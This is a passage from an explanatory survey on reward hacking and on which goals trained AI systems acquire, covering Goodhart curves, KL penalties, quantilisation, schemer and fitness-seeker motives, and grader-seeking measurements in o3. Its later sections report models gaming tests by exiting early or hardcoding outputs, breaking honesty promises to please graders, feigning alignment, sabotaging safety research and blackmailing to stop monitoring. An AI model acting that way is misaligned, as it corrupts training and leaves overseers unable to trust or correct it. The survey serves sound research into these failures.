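The favourable result relies heavily on the error being independent of worth. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which worth is standard normal and the error averages 0 at every level of worth. The error has a standard deviation of 2 when worth lies between −1 and 1, and is 0 otherwise. Neither worth nor error is heavy-tailed, but extreme scores come almost entirely from routines of middling worth, because only those have any error. Kwa and colleagues give 0 as the limit of expected worth as optimisation pressure increases, whereas a direct calculation gives 1, the top of the range where error occurs. With either limit, further pressure eventually stops improving expected worth.

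### Penalties for leaving a trusted policy

Developers who train language models on human feedback usually add a penalty for moving away from a trusted policy $\pi_0$, such as the model before this stage of training. The penalty is based on the *KL divergence*, which measures how far the new policy $\pi$ has changed the probability of each output $x$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_x \pi(x)\,\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}$$

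The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ of the new policy from the trusted one is 0 if the two are the same, and large if the new policy often produces outputs that the trusted one almost never would. Training maximises the average score minus $\lambda D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If a best policy exists, its probability for each output is the trusted policy's probability multiplied by $e^{U/\lambda}$, where $U$ is the output's score, and rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

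With normal worth and error, this raises the average of each by $1/\lambda$ and produces a divergence of $1/\lambda^2$ from the trusted policy. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the score rises by 4, of which 2 is worth and 2 is error. A stronger penalty keeps the model closer to the trusted policy but reduces the gains in worth and error by the same proportion.

With heavy-tailed error, the penalty can fail altogether. Suppose the chance that the error in an answer's score exceeds $x$ is $1/x^3$, for any $x$ above 1. A policy can pick out answers whose error is above some high threshold and produce them slightly more often:

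| Error threshold | Trusted policy exceeds it | New policy exceeds it | KL divergence | Rise in average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 time in a billion | 1 time in 100 | 0.15 | about 15 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 time in a billion billion | 1 time in 100,000 | 0.0003 | about 15 |

As the threshold rises, the same gain in reward requires less divergence from the trusted policy. Almost all the model's answers stay the same, so their average worth also stays close to the trusted policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, although the catastrophe here is only that training fails to improve the answers. They show that such policies exist whenever the trusted policy's reward is heavy-tailed with a finite average, however small the permitted divergence. With a standard normal error, by contrast, a gain of 15 would require a divergence of at least 112.5.

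They don't show that training would find these policies. With an ordinary penalty on divergence, they think reward and divergence would more likely both grow, which may still improve the answers. They worry more about a fixed limit on divergence. Under such a limit, a model that already gets most of its reward from rare, severe hacks can gain more by making those hacks more severe than by improving its normal answers, and it may make its normal answers worse to stay within the limit.

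Researchers tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion, for heavy-tailed rewards. Most samples looked approximately normal, though random text gave an ambiguous result for the larger model. They also searched for text that the larger model would score very highly. The best text they found was so improbable that using it for 1% of answers would add 13.35 to the divergence but less than 0.03 to the average score. However, no search could cover all possible texts, and a light-tailed reward suggests but does not prove that the error is also light-tailed.

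A developer can rule out the heavy-tailed case by capping the reward. This works if extreme rewards are always errors, but very large gains and losses are real and common in financial markets, and a capped reward would give a stock-trading program no incentive to pursue gains or avoid losses beyond the cap.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) describes how training on human feedback also concentrates a model on one fixed weighting of aims, which makes the model less flexible when its users have different priorities.

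### When no increase in the proxy can hurt

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* calls a proxy and a true reward *unhackable* if raising the proxy never lowers the true reward. The first section tested this property on sets of rooms. The paper's main theorem covers systems that may choose their actions at random with any probabilities. If neither reward is constant, the two are unhackable over all such policies only if they are equivalent, meaning that they rank every policy in the same order.

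Suppose an hour of cleaning is truly worth 3 in the kitchen and 1 in the attic, and the proxy pays 2 and 1:

| What the robot does | True reward per hour | Proxy reward per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Always cleans the kitchen | 3 | 2 |
| Always cleans the attic | 1 | 1 |
| Stands idle | 0 | 0 |
| Cleans the kitchen with probability 0.4, otherwise stands idle | 1.2 | 0.8 |

The two rewards rank the first three policies in the same order, but moving from the last of these to the attic raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. The general proof uses the fact that a policy's reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. If the two rewards' sets of weights point in different directions, some small change in those frequencies raises one sum and lowers the other, and a system free to choose any action probabilities can make that change.

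The theorem doesn't establish how likely or how large the loss is. In this example, cleaning the kitchen all the time maximises both the proxy and the true reward. The theorem also doesn't apply to a system that can choose only from a finite list of policies. Nearly every proxy is hackable, so proving that a particular one is hackable isn't much of a criticism. A designer needs to know which changes training is likely to make.

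### What a proxy leaves out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell model a world in which people care about several attributes, all of which draw on the same limited resources, but the proxy includes only some of them. As the system optimises the proxy, it moves resources to the included attributes and eventually drives every omitted one to its minimum. According to *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024), this result applies when resources are used optimally and no slack remains.

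Suppose the robot's battery lasts ten hours a night, and its users care about clean floors and dust-free shelves. The true value of spending $f$ hours on floors and $s$ hours on shelves is $\sqrt f + \sqrt s$. The camera records only floors, so the proxy is $\sqrt f$.

| | Hours on floors | Hours on shelves | Proxy | True worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start, with six hours idle | 2 | 2 | 1.41 | 2.83 |
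| Idle hours moved to floors | 8 | 2 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| Shelf hours moved to floors too | 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |
| Best possible | 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |

At first, optimising the proxy helps, because the robot uses idle hours for the extra sweeping. It does harm only once the idle hours run out and more time on the floor means less time on the shelves. The harm therefore depends on the two tasks competing for the robot's time. If sweeping the floor also reduced the dust on the shelves, or if a second robot looked after them, the shelves might not get dustier.

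Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The first is to hold the omitted attributes fixed. In the example, this would leave two hours for the shelves and give a true worth of 4.24, only a little below the best. This requires someone to know what the proxy omits. The second is for people to keep revising the proxy as the system works, which takes continuing human effort.

Stopping at the right moment would achieve the same 4.24 without a list of omissions. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski et al., 2023) explains geometrically when that moment comes. It treats each policy as a point in a bounded shape. The point's coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each state. Training moves the point in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. Inside the shape, this also raises the true reward, as long as the directions of the two rewards are less than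 90 degrees apart. When the point reaches a wall of the shape, it has to turn and follow the wall, which may lower the true reward.

One stopping rule requires an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training stops as soon as its current direction would lower any reward within that limit. This guarantees that the true reward never falls, but training can stop while the true reward could still improve, because some other reward within the limit would fall. The designer also has to know the angle well enough to set the limit, since the guarantee no longer holds if the limit is too small.

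### The curves of 2022

Measuring the turning point with people would take an enormous number of ratings, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard. They used it to label pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They optimised against a proxy and recorded the gold score.

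With *best-of-n* sampling, a model writes $n$ answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. The other method was reinforcement learning. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, they fitted the gold score with

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive numbers that differ between the two methods and vary smoothly with the size of the proxy model. Both curves rise, peak and fall. The best-of-*n* curve returns to its starting level at twice the distance of its peak, or four times the divergence. For reinforcement learning, the return comes at about 2.7 times the distance, or 7.4 times the divergence.

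In these experiments, a KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold score at a given divergence. It acted much like stopping early, and so had the same drawback.

With independent normal error, the gold score would keep rising linearly with $d$, so the second term in each formula needs another explanation. Since the open reward models they tested had light tails, Kwa and colleagues suspect that the error depends on the worth, and that answers with high error tend to have low worth. They also acknowledge that the reward models in the 2022 experiments may have had heavier tails than theirs.

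The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) offers a hypothesis about why such dependence should be common. A reward model compresses many qualities into one number, so a valid proof and a convincing fabrication can get the same score. The fabrication is often easier to produce, so harder optimisation shifts the trained model towards it. Length, flattery and neat formatting can raise a score in the same way. The hypothesis fits the padded solutions that Rahman's group observed when training on step rewards.

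Gao and colleagues warned against extrapolating their 2022 curves, because their models weren't capable enough to manipulate the proxy on purpose. Models have since become much more capable, and GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated in METR's tests. Smooth curves like these can't be used to predict when a model will discover a new way to cheat.

In the same year, Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt reported abrupt changes of this kind. They trained agents of varying capability on flawed rewards in simulated settings, including traffic control, blood-sugar control and pandemic management. In one traffic task, the proxy was the average speed of all cars, while the true objective was a short commute. Smaller networks learned to let cars merge smoothly onto a motorway. Networks above a certain size learned to block the slip road, which kept motorway traffic moving fast while the merging cars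 waited. The proxy rose but the true reward dropped sharply, and a developer who had tested only the smaller networks would have had no warning of this.

### Proxies that correlate under a reference policy

In 2024, Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan proposed a definition of reward hacking that specifies where a proxy works. They measure the correlation $r$ between proxy and true reward over the states and actions visited by a *reference policy*, such as one that people already trust. Elsewhere, the two may differ without limit. Reward hacking means optimising such a proxy and ending up with less true reward than the reference policy earned. This test is narrower than unhackability because it ignores losses that still leave the system better than the reference policy.

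ORPO, a proposed remedy, penalises a policy for visiting different states from the reference policy. The KL penalty used on a language model's outputs instead compares the probabilities of single actions. That comparison can miss a large difference in the states visited, because a small change in one action can lead a robot into a part of a building that the reference policy never enters.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, go further and train against the worst true reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. They prove that the gain in true reward over the reference policy is at least

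$$r\,E - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - E^2}$$

Here $E$ is the rise in the average proxy reward. The number $\chi^2$ measures how much the new policy changes the frequency of each state and action, and can't be smaller than $E^2$. Rewards are in standard deviations under the reference policy. For a policy that raises the proxy by one standard deviation, the formula gives:

| Change in visits, $\chi^2$ | Guaranteed gain at $r = 0.4$ | Guaranteed gain at $r = 0.9$ |
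|---|---|---|
| 1.0, the smallest possible | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| 1.1 | 0.11 | 0.76 |
| 2.0 | −0.52 | 0.46 |

With a weak proxy, the guarantee holds only if the policy changes almost nothing except what the proxy directly rewards. If the policy enters even one state that the reference policy never visits, the $\chi^2$ divergence between them is infinite and the guarantee is lost.

Liu and colleagues tested their method in five settings: traffic, pandemic and blood-sugar simulations, a small tomato-watering grid, and training a language model on a learned reward. Their policies did better than ORPO's against the worst-case reward and remained competitive on the true reward. Part of ORPO's weakness came from how it was implemented. ORPO uses a network to estimate how much the visits have changed, and training that network for longer made ORPO more robust too.

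Liu and colleagues exclude from their reported worst cases any run that entered states the reference policy had not visited. They separately report how often this happened, but the proxy is least trustworthy in those states. In the language-model test, a 70-million-parameter network supplied the proxy reward and an 8-billion-parameter network supplied the "true" reward, so the test measures agreement with a larger model, not with people. The correlation is also unknown in practice. Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept the one that gave the best worst-case result. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for blood sugar. Setting the value low makes the policy cautious and misses improvements, while setting it too high gives a safety guarantee that the proxy can't support.

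A second proposed version is for cases where the designer knows which features matter, such as commuting time and acceleration, but not how much. It rules out implausible rewards, which removes some of the first version's caution. It performed worse when the true reward included features missing from the designer's list, which is again the problem of omitted attributes.

### Ensembles and quantilisation

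A developer can train several reward models and distrust scores on which they disagree, instead of restricting the policy. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) describes a method that reduces a reward when an ensemble of value networks disagrees about it or when human ratings vary. The preprint reports that this method led to up to 93.6% fewer incidents of reward hacking than the methods it was compared with. The tests used small grid worlds and simulated walking robots, with three artificial annotators in place of people.

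The method assumes that the proxy is most wrong where the networks or raters are least certain. If they all mistake a waxed floor for a clean one, they agree and the reward stays high. The method also discourages good but unfamiliar actions. In Liu and colleagues' language-model test, an ensemble of reward models improved only a little on the reference policy's true reward, and did worse than their own method in the worst case.

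*Quantilisation*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, limits the pressure itself. A quantiliser doesn't take the action with the highest score. It ranks the actions that a trusted policy might take, and picks at random from the top fraction $q$, keeping their relative probabilities. No action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as before, so the expected cost of any harm that the trusted policy might do rises by at most that factor, whatever form the harm takes. With normal worth and error, the trade-off looks like this:

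| Fraction $q$ | Expected true worth | Expected harm, at most |
|---|---|---|
| All actions | 0 | The trusted policy's |
| Top 10% | 1.24 | 10 times the trusted policy's |
| Top 1% | 1.88 | 100 times |
| Top 0.1% | 2.38 | 1,000 times |

Each tenfold rise in the possible harm adds less value than the last. Demski and Garrabrant explain that such methods are appealing because typical outputs avoid the extremal form of Goodhart's law, while optimising too hard leads outside what is typical. The advice from Everitt's group to choose at random among states with high observed reward works on the same principle. The guarantee depends on how safe the trusted policy is. If that policy sets fire to the building once in a million nights, a quantiliser at 0.1% might do so once in a thousand. The bound also covers only one choice at a time, so a system that quantilises each small step separately can drift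 much further from the trusted policy over a long task than one that quantilises whole plans.

### When the loss becomes catastrophic

Almost all the failures so far leave the building somewhat dirtier or an answer somewhat worse. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that comparing a system with the best possible one can't separate such losses from disasters, since a system can fall short of the best and still be useful. They use two other points of comparison. *Baseline value* is the value people would get if nobody deployed the system. *Orthogonal value* is the value of a course of events unrelated to what people want, such as one that leaves a building's contents arranged at random.

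Suppose the building is worth 100 to its users without a robot and 0 with everything in a random arrangement. A robot that breaks a vase might leave it worth 99.9, which is harmful but not catastrophic. A robot that leaves it worth 20 has destroyed most of the value people had built up. A robot could do this much damage without malice, though a malicious system could do still worse.

In a companion paper, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much a designer would have to communicate to prevent such a result. They consider a highly capable agent that maximises a fixed proxy based only on outcomes, and they attribute the danger to its competence. An untrained humanoid robot moves its joints at random, falls over and does little harm, but a superintelligent robot maximising an arbitrary function of its camera images could rearrange the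 world to suit that function.

Their theorem gives a minimum number of bits of information about the true reward that a safe proxy must contain:

$$\text{bits} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\left[a \log_2\frac{a}{q} + (1-a)\log_2\frac{1-a}{1-q}\right]$$

Here $a$ is the lowest value that counts as safe, and $q$ is the average value of optimising an unrelated reward plus half its standard deviation. The number $p$ is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. A small $p$ raises the requirement because the designer can't know which good outcomes will be achievable, and so has to describe a great many.

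With $a = 0.5$, $q = 0.01$ and $p$ of one in a billion, the minimum is about 2.3 billion bits, or 290 megabytes. A choice between two options conveys at most one bit, so people would have to make at least 2.3 billion comparisons. Marklund and colleagues expect the minimum to be much higher in real cases, because specifying even one safe outcome in full could take terabytes.

The size of the bound depends on an assumption about how preferences generalise. In the basic theorem, learning that one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other. An extended version allows groups of outcomes that share the same value, but still assumes no connection between groups. People's preferences have far more structure, since someone who dislikes a fire in the kitchen will dislike one in the attic too. A learner that starts with the right structure might need far fewer bits, but the theorem doesn't give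 a number.

They also prove a more hopeful result, *Goldilocks' law*. For any amount of information, however small, some proxy containing no more than that amount lets the agent do better than the best uninformed policy, provided the agent's departure from a baseline policy is suitably limited. The only condition is that some of the equally good starting policies turn out to be truly better than others. The result gives no way to find the right limit. A limit tight enough to be safe may also exclude what people most want from a very capable system, such as a cure for cancer that nobody yet knows how to find.

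Marklund and colleagues suggest updating the proxy as the agent acts and people respond. Their theorem assumes a fixed objective, so it doesn't cover this approach. It also doesn't directly cover a system whose developers freeze its parameters before deployment, because that system is no longer optimising the proxy. The theorem applies to such a system only if the system has learned to behave as though it were still optimising the proxy.

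## Which goals a trained system ends up with

Training on a proxy can leave a system pursuing that proxy, the intended objective, or a mixture of things that correlated with reward during training. These goals can all produce the same behaviour until circumstances change.

### The coin at the end of the level

In 2021, Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs through a level full of obstacles and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When Langosco's group moved it, the trained agents often ran past it to the end. They still avoided the obstacles, so they had kept their skills but used them to reach the wrong place. This became a standard example of goal misgeneralisation. When the group varied the coin's position in training, the agents went for the coin more often.

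*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) gives a similar case from medicine. A network meant to recognise pneumonia in X-rays learned to recognise which hospital had taken the image. Here too, a designer who suspects the problem can add training examples in which the two cues disagree.

### How reward changes a policy

A basic *policy-gradient* method, one of the standard ways to train a policy, changes the policy's parameters $\theta$ after each action $a$ in state $s$ by

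$$\Delta\theta = \alpha \cdot R \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

The last factor is the direction to move the parameters to make that action more likely in that state. The learning rate $\alpha$ and the return $R$ set how far they move, and a negative $R$ reverses the direction. In practice, $R$ is usually the return minus an average. The policy doesn't need to represent reward.

Suppose the cleaning robot uses two features of the image, darkness $x_1$ and grittiness $x_2$, to decide whether to scrub a patch. It scrubs with probability $\sigma(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2)$, where $\sigma$ again turns a score into a probability and the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ start at 0. The training building has pale floors and dark, gritty dirt, and darkness registers twice as strongly as grittiness, so every dirty patch has $x = (2, 1)$. The robot scrubs a dirty patch and earns a reward of $R = 1$.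 For this policy, the update adds $\alpha R(1-\pi)x$ to the weights, where $\pi$ is the probability of scrubbing. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\pi = 0.5$, the weights become 1 and 0.5.

| Patch | Darkness, grit | Chance of scrubbing before | Chance after one reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark dirt on a pale floor | 2, 1 | 50% | 92% |
| Clean black tile | 2, 0 | 50% | 88% |
| Flour on a black tile | 0, 1 | 50% | 62% |

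After one reward for removing real dirt, the robot is more likely to scrub a clean black tile than to clean up flour. A reward of 2 would have doubled both weights and kept their ratio, so a larger reward wouldn't correct the mistake. Neither weight represents reward, the camera's score or a clean building. In a larger network, the same kind of update might strengthen a plan to earn reward, but only if the network is already making such plans.

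### The case against reward as the target

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that training with a policy gradient will not, in general, produce a *reward optimiser*. He defines this as a system that, when it can either get reward or complete its task but not both, reliably chooses the reward. He suggests calling reward a "cognition-updater" to avoid the pleasant associations of "reward".

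In Turner's example, an agent puts rubbish in a bin, and a person then presses a button that delivers the reward. Each press strengthens whatever the agent was computing at the time, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. The agent later learns that the button causes the reward. Turner asks why it would then press the button itself, since training has never strengthened a decision made for the sake of reward. It might even avoid the button if it cares about putting rubbish away and predicts that pressing the button would turn it into an agent that presses buttons.

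Training selects systems that earn a lot of reward, but Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours reaching red objects as much as earning reward. Like Yudkowsky, he also points to evolution, which did not make reproductive success people's main aim.

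Another objection is that some learning algorithms provably converge on the policy with the highest return. Turner answers that these proofs assume the agent tries every action. An agent that tried every action even once would soon destroy itself, so a real agent will leave many untried, possibly including pressing its own reward button.

Turner and Quintin Pope later developed *shard theory*, in which training builds many separate influences on behaviour, or "shards", each active in situations like those that formed it. A robot might have one shard for dark patches and another for charging stations. The theory fits CoinRun well, but because it allows for many possible shards, it is hard to predict which ones a given training process will produce, or which will guide behaviour when two conflict.

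### The case that capable systems learn to seek reward

In the comments on the essay, Paul Christiano objected that a system with a sophisticated understanding of the world will usually get more reward by choosing actions it expects to lead to reward than by trying to complete the task. Training should therefore move it towards seeking reward over time. He thought that leaving some actions untried would prevent this only if reward matched task completion perfectly in practice.

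Suppose the robot's camera misjudges one patch in twenty. A robot that tries to make patches register as clean scores slightly higher on those patches than one that tries to clean them, and training can reward that difference thousands of times a day. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, made the same distinction. He found Turner's conclusion plausible if reward and task differ only when a system seizes control of its reward, since training can keep such cases out. He found it less plausible if small differences are always present, because the system then has many chances to learn that following the reward gets more reward. Steven Byrnes replied that a small advantage need not be decisive, because other features of the algorithm, such as a penalty on complicated solutions, can favour a policy that gets slightly less reward.

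The goals a system ends up with also depend on the type of algorithm. A note added to Turner's essay in 2023 limits its claims to policy-gradient methods without a model of the world. A planner that chooses the plan with the highest predicted reward is pursuing reward by design. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a 2024 forum question, reports that the writer known as gwern disagreed with Turner and argued that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms.

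Turner's argument is also weaker for language models. His rubbish-collecting agent learns about reward late, after its other habits have formed. A language model is trained on text about reward, graders and test suites before its reinforcement learning begins. It can therefore produce thoughts about them from the start, and reinforcement learning can strengthen those thoughts. Turner wrote in 2022 that he had not yet analysed this case. He has since accepted that this early exposure makes reward-seeking more likely than he had thought, but he still expects that ordinary training won't produce a system that mainly tries to maximise the reward signal.

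### Why varied training might favour it

Turner himself mentioned another reason for doubt. If an agent trains on many kinds of task, thoughts about reward can earn reinforcement on all of them, while skill at mazes earns it only in mazes. A toy model published in March 2026 turns this into mathematics. Let $p$ be the chance that a model reasons about its grader before acting, $q_G$ its chance of success when it does, and $q_L$ its chance when it relies on skills specific to the task. Its expected reward on the task is

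$$J = p\,q_G + (1-p)\,q_L$$

Training can raise $J$ by making reasoning about the grader more common or by improving the specific skill. If one measures both on a log-odds scale, the strength of the push on each is

$$\text{on } p:\; p(1-p)(q_G - q_L), \qquad \text{on } q_L:\; (1-p)\,q_L(1-q_L)$$

With invented values of $p = 0.001$, $q_G = 0.8$ and $q_L = 0.5$, the push on $p$ is 0.0003, while the push on the specific skill is 0.25, over 800 times as strong. On a single task, the specific skill catches up long before reasoning about the grader becomes common, which removes the advantage of such reasoning.

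Suppose instead that the model trains on many tasks, that reasoning about graders transfers fully between them, and that specific skills don't transfer. The pushes on $p$ add up across tasks, so with about 830 tasks their total matches the push on each specific skill. If reasoning about the grader is ten times as common at the start, about 83 tasks are enough. More varied training, which would have helped in CoinRun, could therefore encourage reward-seeking.

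The model relies on two assumptions that may be false: that thinking about the grader helps on average, and that this habit transfers at least as well as other skills. A system that spends its time guessing how a hidden grader scores might do worse than one that just writes good code. To use the model for prediction, someone would first have to measure how much the habit helps and how well it transfers in real systems.

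### Motives that training rewards equally

In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris published the *behavioral selection model*, which compares possible motives by how well they would get themselves selected. It starts from a graph of what an AI system's actions can cause. For an agent that writes code, the main path runs roughly like this:

- code → passing tests → high reward → reinforcement in training → influence over the deployed system → long-term power

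A motive can aim at any point on this path. The model groups those that do best in training into three families:

| Family | What it aims at | Why it earns reward in training |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seekers | Reward, or influence in deployment, for its own sake | Reward leads to being selected |
| Schemers | Something that influence would allow later, such as long-term power | The system has to be selected first |
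| Kludges | A collection of earlier steps, such as passing tests and pleasing the user | Together, these steps produce high reward |

If exploiting a flaw in a test earns more reward, the best-adapted members of all three families will exploit it. Since the reward they earn in training doesn't distinguish between them, which family a system ends up in depends on other factors, such as which motives are simplest for a network to learn.

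*Fitness-Seekers*, a January 2026 essay by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, argues that this favours fitness-seekers over schemers. Both have one goal that applies to every task, but a schemer must also remember that it seeks reward only to serve a later goal, and check whether that is still the best plan. If the system never uses this extra reasoning in training, the reasoning may gradually disappear, leaving a system that wants to be selected as an end in itself.

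Redwood Research distinguishes several kinds of fitness-seeker. One seeks high reward for the whole episode, and another seeks only a high return on its current action. Developers usually give a language model one reward at the end of a task, so without discounting, each action's return equals the reward for the episode and the two kinds behave alike. The second kind may be less likely to take over, since doing so in one action would be nearly impossible. It could still cooperate across actions, though, because if it gained control of the reward during one action, it could reward the others with little sacrifice.

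An *influence-seeker* has the goal of being the system that does the work in deployment, even if it has to give up reward. Many training algorithms might favour it because they limit how much one update can change an action's probability, usually to about 20%. Past that limit, extra return brings no extra reinforcement, so a system that takes risks for enormous returns gets reinforced less than one that aims directly at its own future influence.

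To tell these kinds apart, Redwood Research proposes *honest tests*. Developers would offer a system full control over its own training in an isolated container, tell it the truth about the situation, and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A system that wants reward now should accept, even if it knows the developers will then retrain it. An influence-seeker should decline, because it could lose its place in deployment by accepting.

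A system may not believe the offer, especially if developers have trained earlier versions not to accept it. Such training can also make the problem worse by removing the reward-seekers that developers can detect and leaving behind influence-seekers, schemers, or reward-seekers that have learned to distrust the test. Developers can avoid this by not training against the test, but they may then have a system that keeps failing it while competitors move ahead.

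The main objection to this approach is that training may not find the motives that would do best. What a system learns early can block later changes, and a rough collection of habits may earn enough reward that nothing replaces it. Redwood Research grants that it is hard to know how close a real system comes to the optimum, but thinks the approach is useful where selection is strong and nothing prevents the system from finding other motives. It also expects motives to be mixed. A system that mostly seeks reward might also care somewhat about its users or have a small desire for long-term power, and could act on either once it believes training is over.

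Even an accurate account of which goals training selects would leave out how those goals change afterwards. Redwood Research doubts that a desire for reward would survive reflection by the system, since "reward" means little in many situations outside training and a system whose goal concerns only the present has no reason to preserve that goal. People's goals also change as they think and learn from one another, and systems with shared memories might influence each other's goals too.

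### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark's group, from OpenAI and the safety research organisation Apollo Research, set out to test for reward-seeking directly. They define it as how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. This definition is broader than Turner's concept of a reward optimiser because it includes systems that please graders only as a means to another goal.

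Stating the grader's preferences in the prompt doesn't work well, because models can recognise the test. In one example, GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between its grader and its user as a test and wrote the code in the user's preferred style. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the models' beliefs with *synthetic document finetuning*, which trains a model on thousands of artificial articles, memos and transcripts that treat some claim as true. The model then tends to act as if the claim were true.

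Documents about the grader alone would leave the result unclear. A helpful model that learns that graders like one style of code might infer that users like it too. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style, and concluded that the leadership would want to comply. The solution was to train two copies of each model with opposite conflicts. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers style $f$ and users prefer the alternative, written $\neg f$. In the other's, the preferences are reversed. If $R$ is how often a copy uses style $f$, the gap is

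$$R(\text{grader } f,\ \text{users } \neg f) - R(\text{grader } \neg f,\ \text{users } f)$$

A positive gap means the model favors the grader. The styles differed only in trivial ways, such as single or double quotation marks, so neither was better. The team tested the method on three models it had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had learned to please.

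They then applied it to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities training run that included no safety training. In the most serious test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could complete its task only by breaking the promise. In the documents, either the grader rewarded completing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
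|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended almost entirely on what it believed the grader wanted. The gap between the two copies' honesty rates is more informative than either rate alone, because all the documents discussed honesty and may have made both copies more likely to consider it. Across 14 coding tests of the trivial styles, the model also sided with the grader more often as the run went on, although the strength of the trend varied. Its preferences between other authorities changed little, so it wasn't just becoming more responsive to instructions in general.

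The team also tested gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, before and after training it to exploit flawed tests. The average gap rose from 33 to 86 points. The unmodified model's 33-point gap suggests that some reward-seeking is present even without deliberate training to cheat.

These results are hard to reconcile with the view that models learn only to do their tasks. They mainly cover programming, and they don't show that released models behave this way, since safety training might change the result. They also don't fully answer Turner. A model that breaks a promise in order to complete its task still completes the task, whereas his reward optimiser would give up the task for the reward. Højmark and colleagues report one case closer to his definition. A user asked for an odd number, data in the prompt showed that the grader rewarded even ones, and the late version of o3 gave an even number.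 But they chose this example as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

### Misalignment that spreads from reward hacking

Training a system on one task can also change its motives in very different tasks. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained a language model to write insecure code without warning the user, and found that it also gave harmful or deceptive answers to unrelated questions. They called this *emergent misalignment*, where "misalignment" means pursuing aims the developers don't want.

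In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues found the same effect after reinforcement learning. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes how models that learned to exploit the graders of coding tasks went on to pretend to share their developers' aims, sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. The most reliable remedy MacDiarmid's group tested was *inoculation prompting*, in which researchers tell the model in the training prompt that exploiting the grader is acceptable. The models still learned to cheat, but they did not develop the wider misalignment.

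Inoculation prompting fits the update rule, because the prompt is part of the state $s$ and reward strengthens cheating in the context where it occurred. The prompt includes an extra sentence that permits cheating, so the reward no longer strengthens cheating in a context where the model represents it as something its developers would object to.

Anthropic's persona selection model (2026) offers a broader explanation. In this view, a language model learns from its original training text to imitate many kinds of character, and later training makes some of them more likely to appear. If people who cheat on tests tend to be untrustworthy in that text, rewarding a model for cheating makes it act like an untrustworthy character in other ways. If the model has permission to cheat, cheating no longer implies an untrustworthy character. Miles Wang and colleagues reported in 2025 that features inside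 a model that correspond to misaligned characters control emergent misalignment, which supports this explanation.

Long reinforcement learning might produce behaviour that no character in the training text would show, which would count against this view. The growing attention to graders in o3 could be an example. A defender could reply that the training text includes many stories about AI systems obsessed with reward, so reinforcement learning might just be bringing out that character. It would help to train a model on text without such stories and see whether it still comes to follow its grader.

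Jose and Stastny repeated the main experiment with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model. They changed the tests for 103 programming problems to make the tests incorrect. The model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran, or by recognising the test inputs and returning the expected outputs. The prompt hinted at both tricks. They then measured misalignment with ten scores. Eight came from simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The other two measured whether the model would use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system, and whether it would falsely accuse a colleague of breaking the law to gain influence.

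Models that learned to cheat became more misaligned, starting when the cheating began. In runs where the model never learned to cheat, misalignment did not increase. Models that cheated with permission scored about the same on misalignment as models that never cheated. These results independently support both findings of MacDiarmid's group, though they come from one model and one environment.

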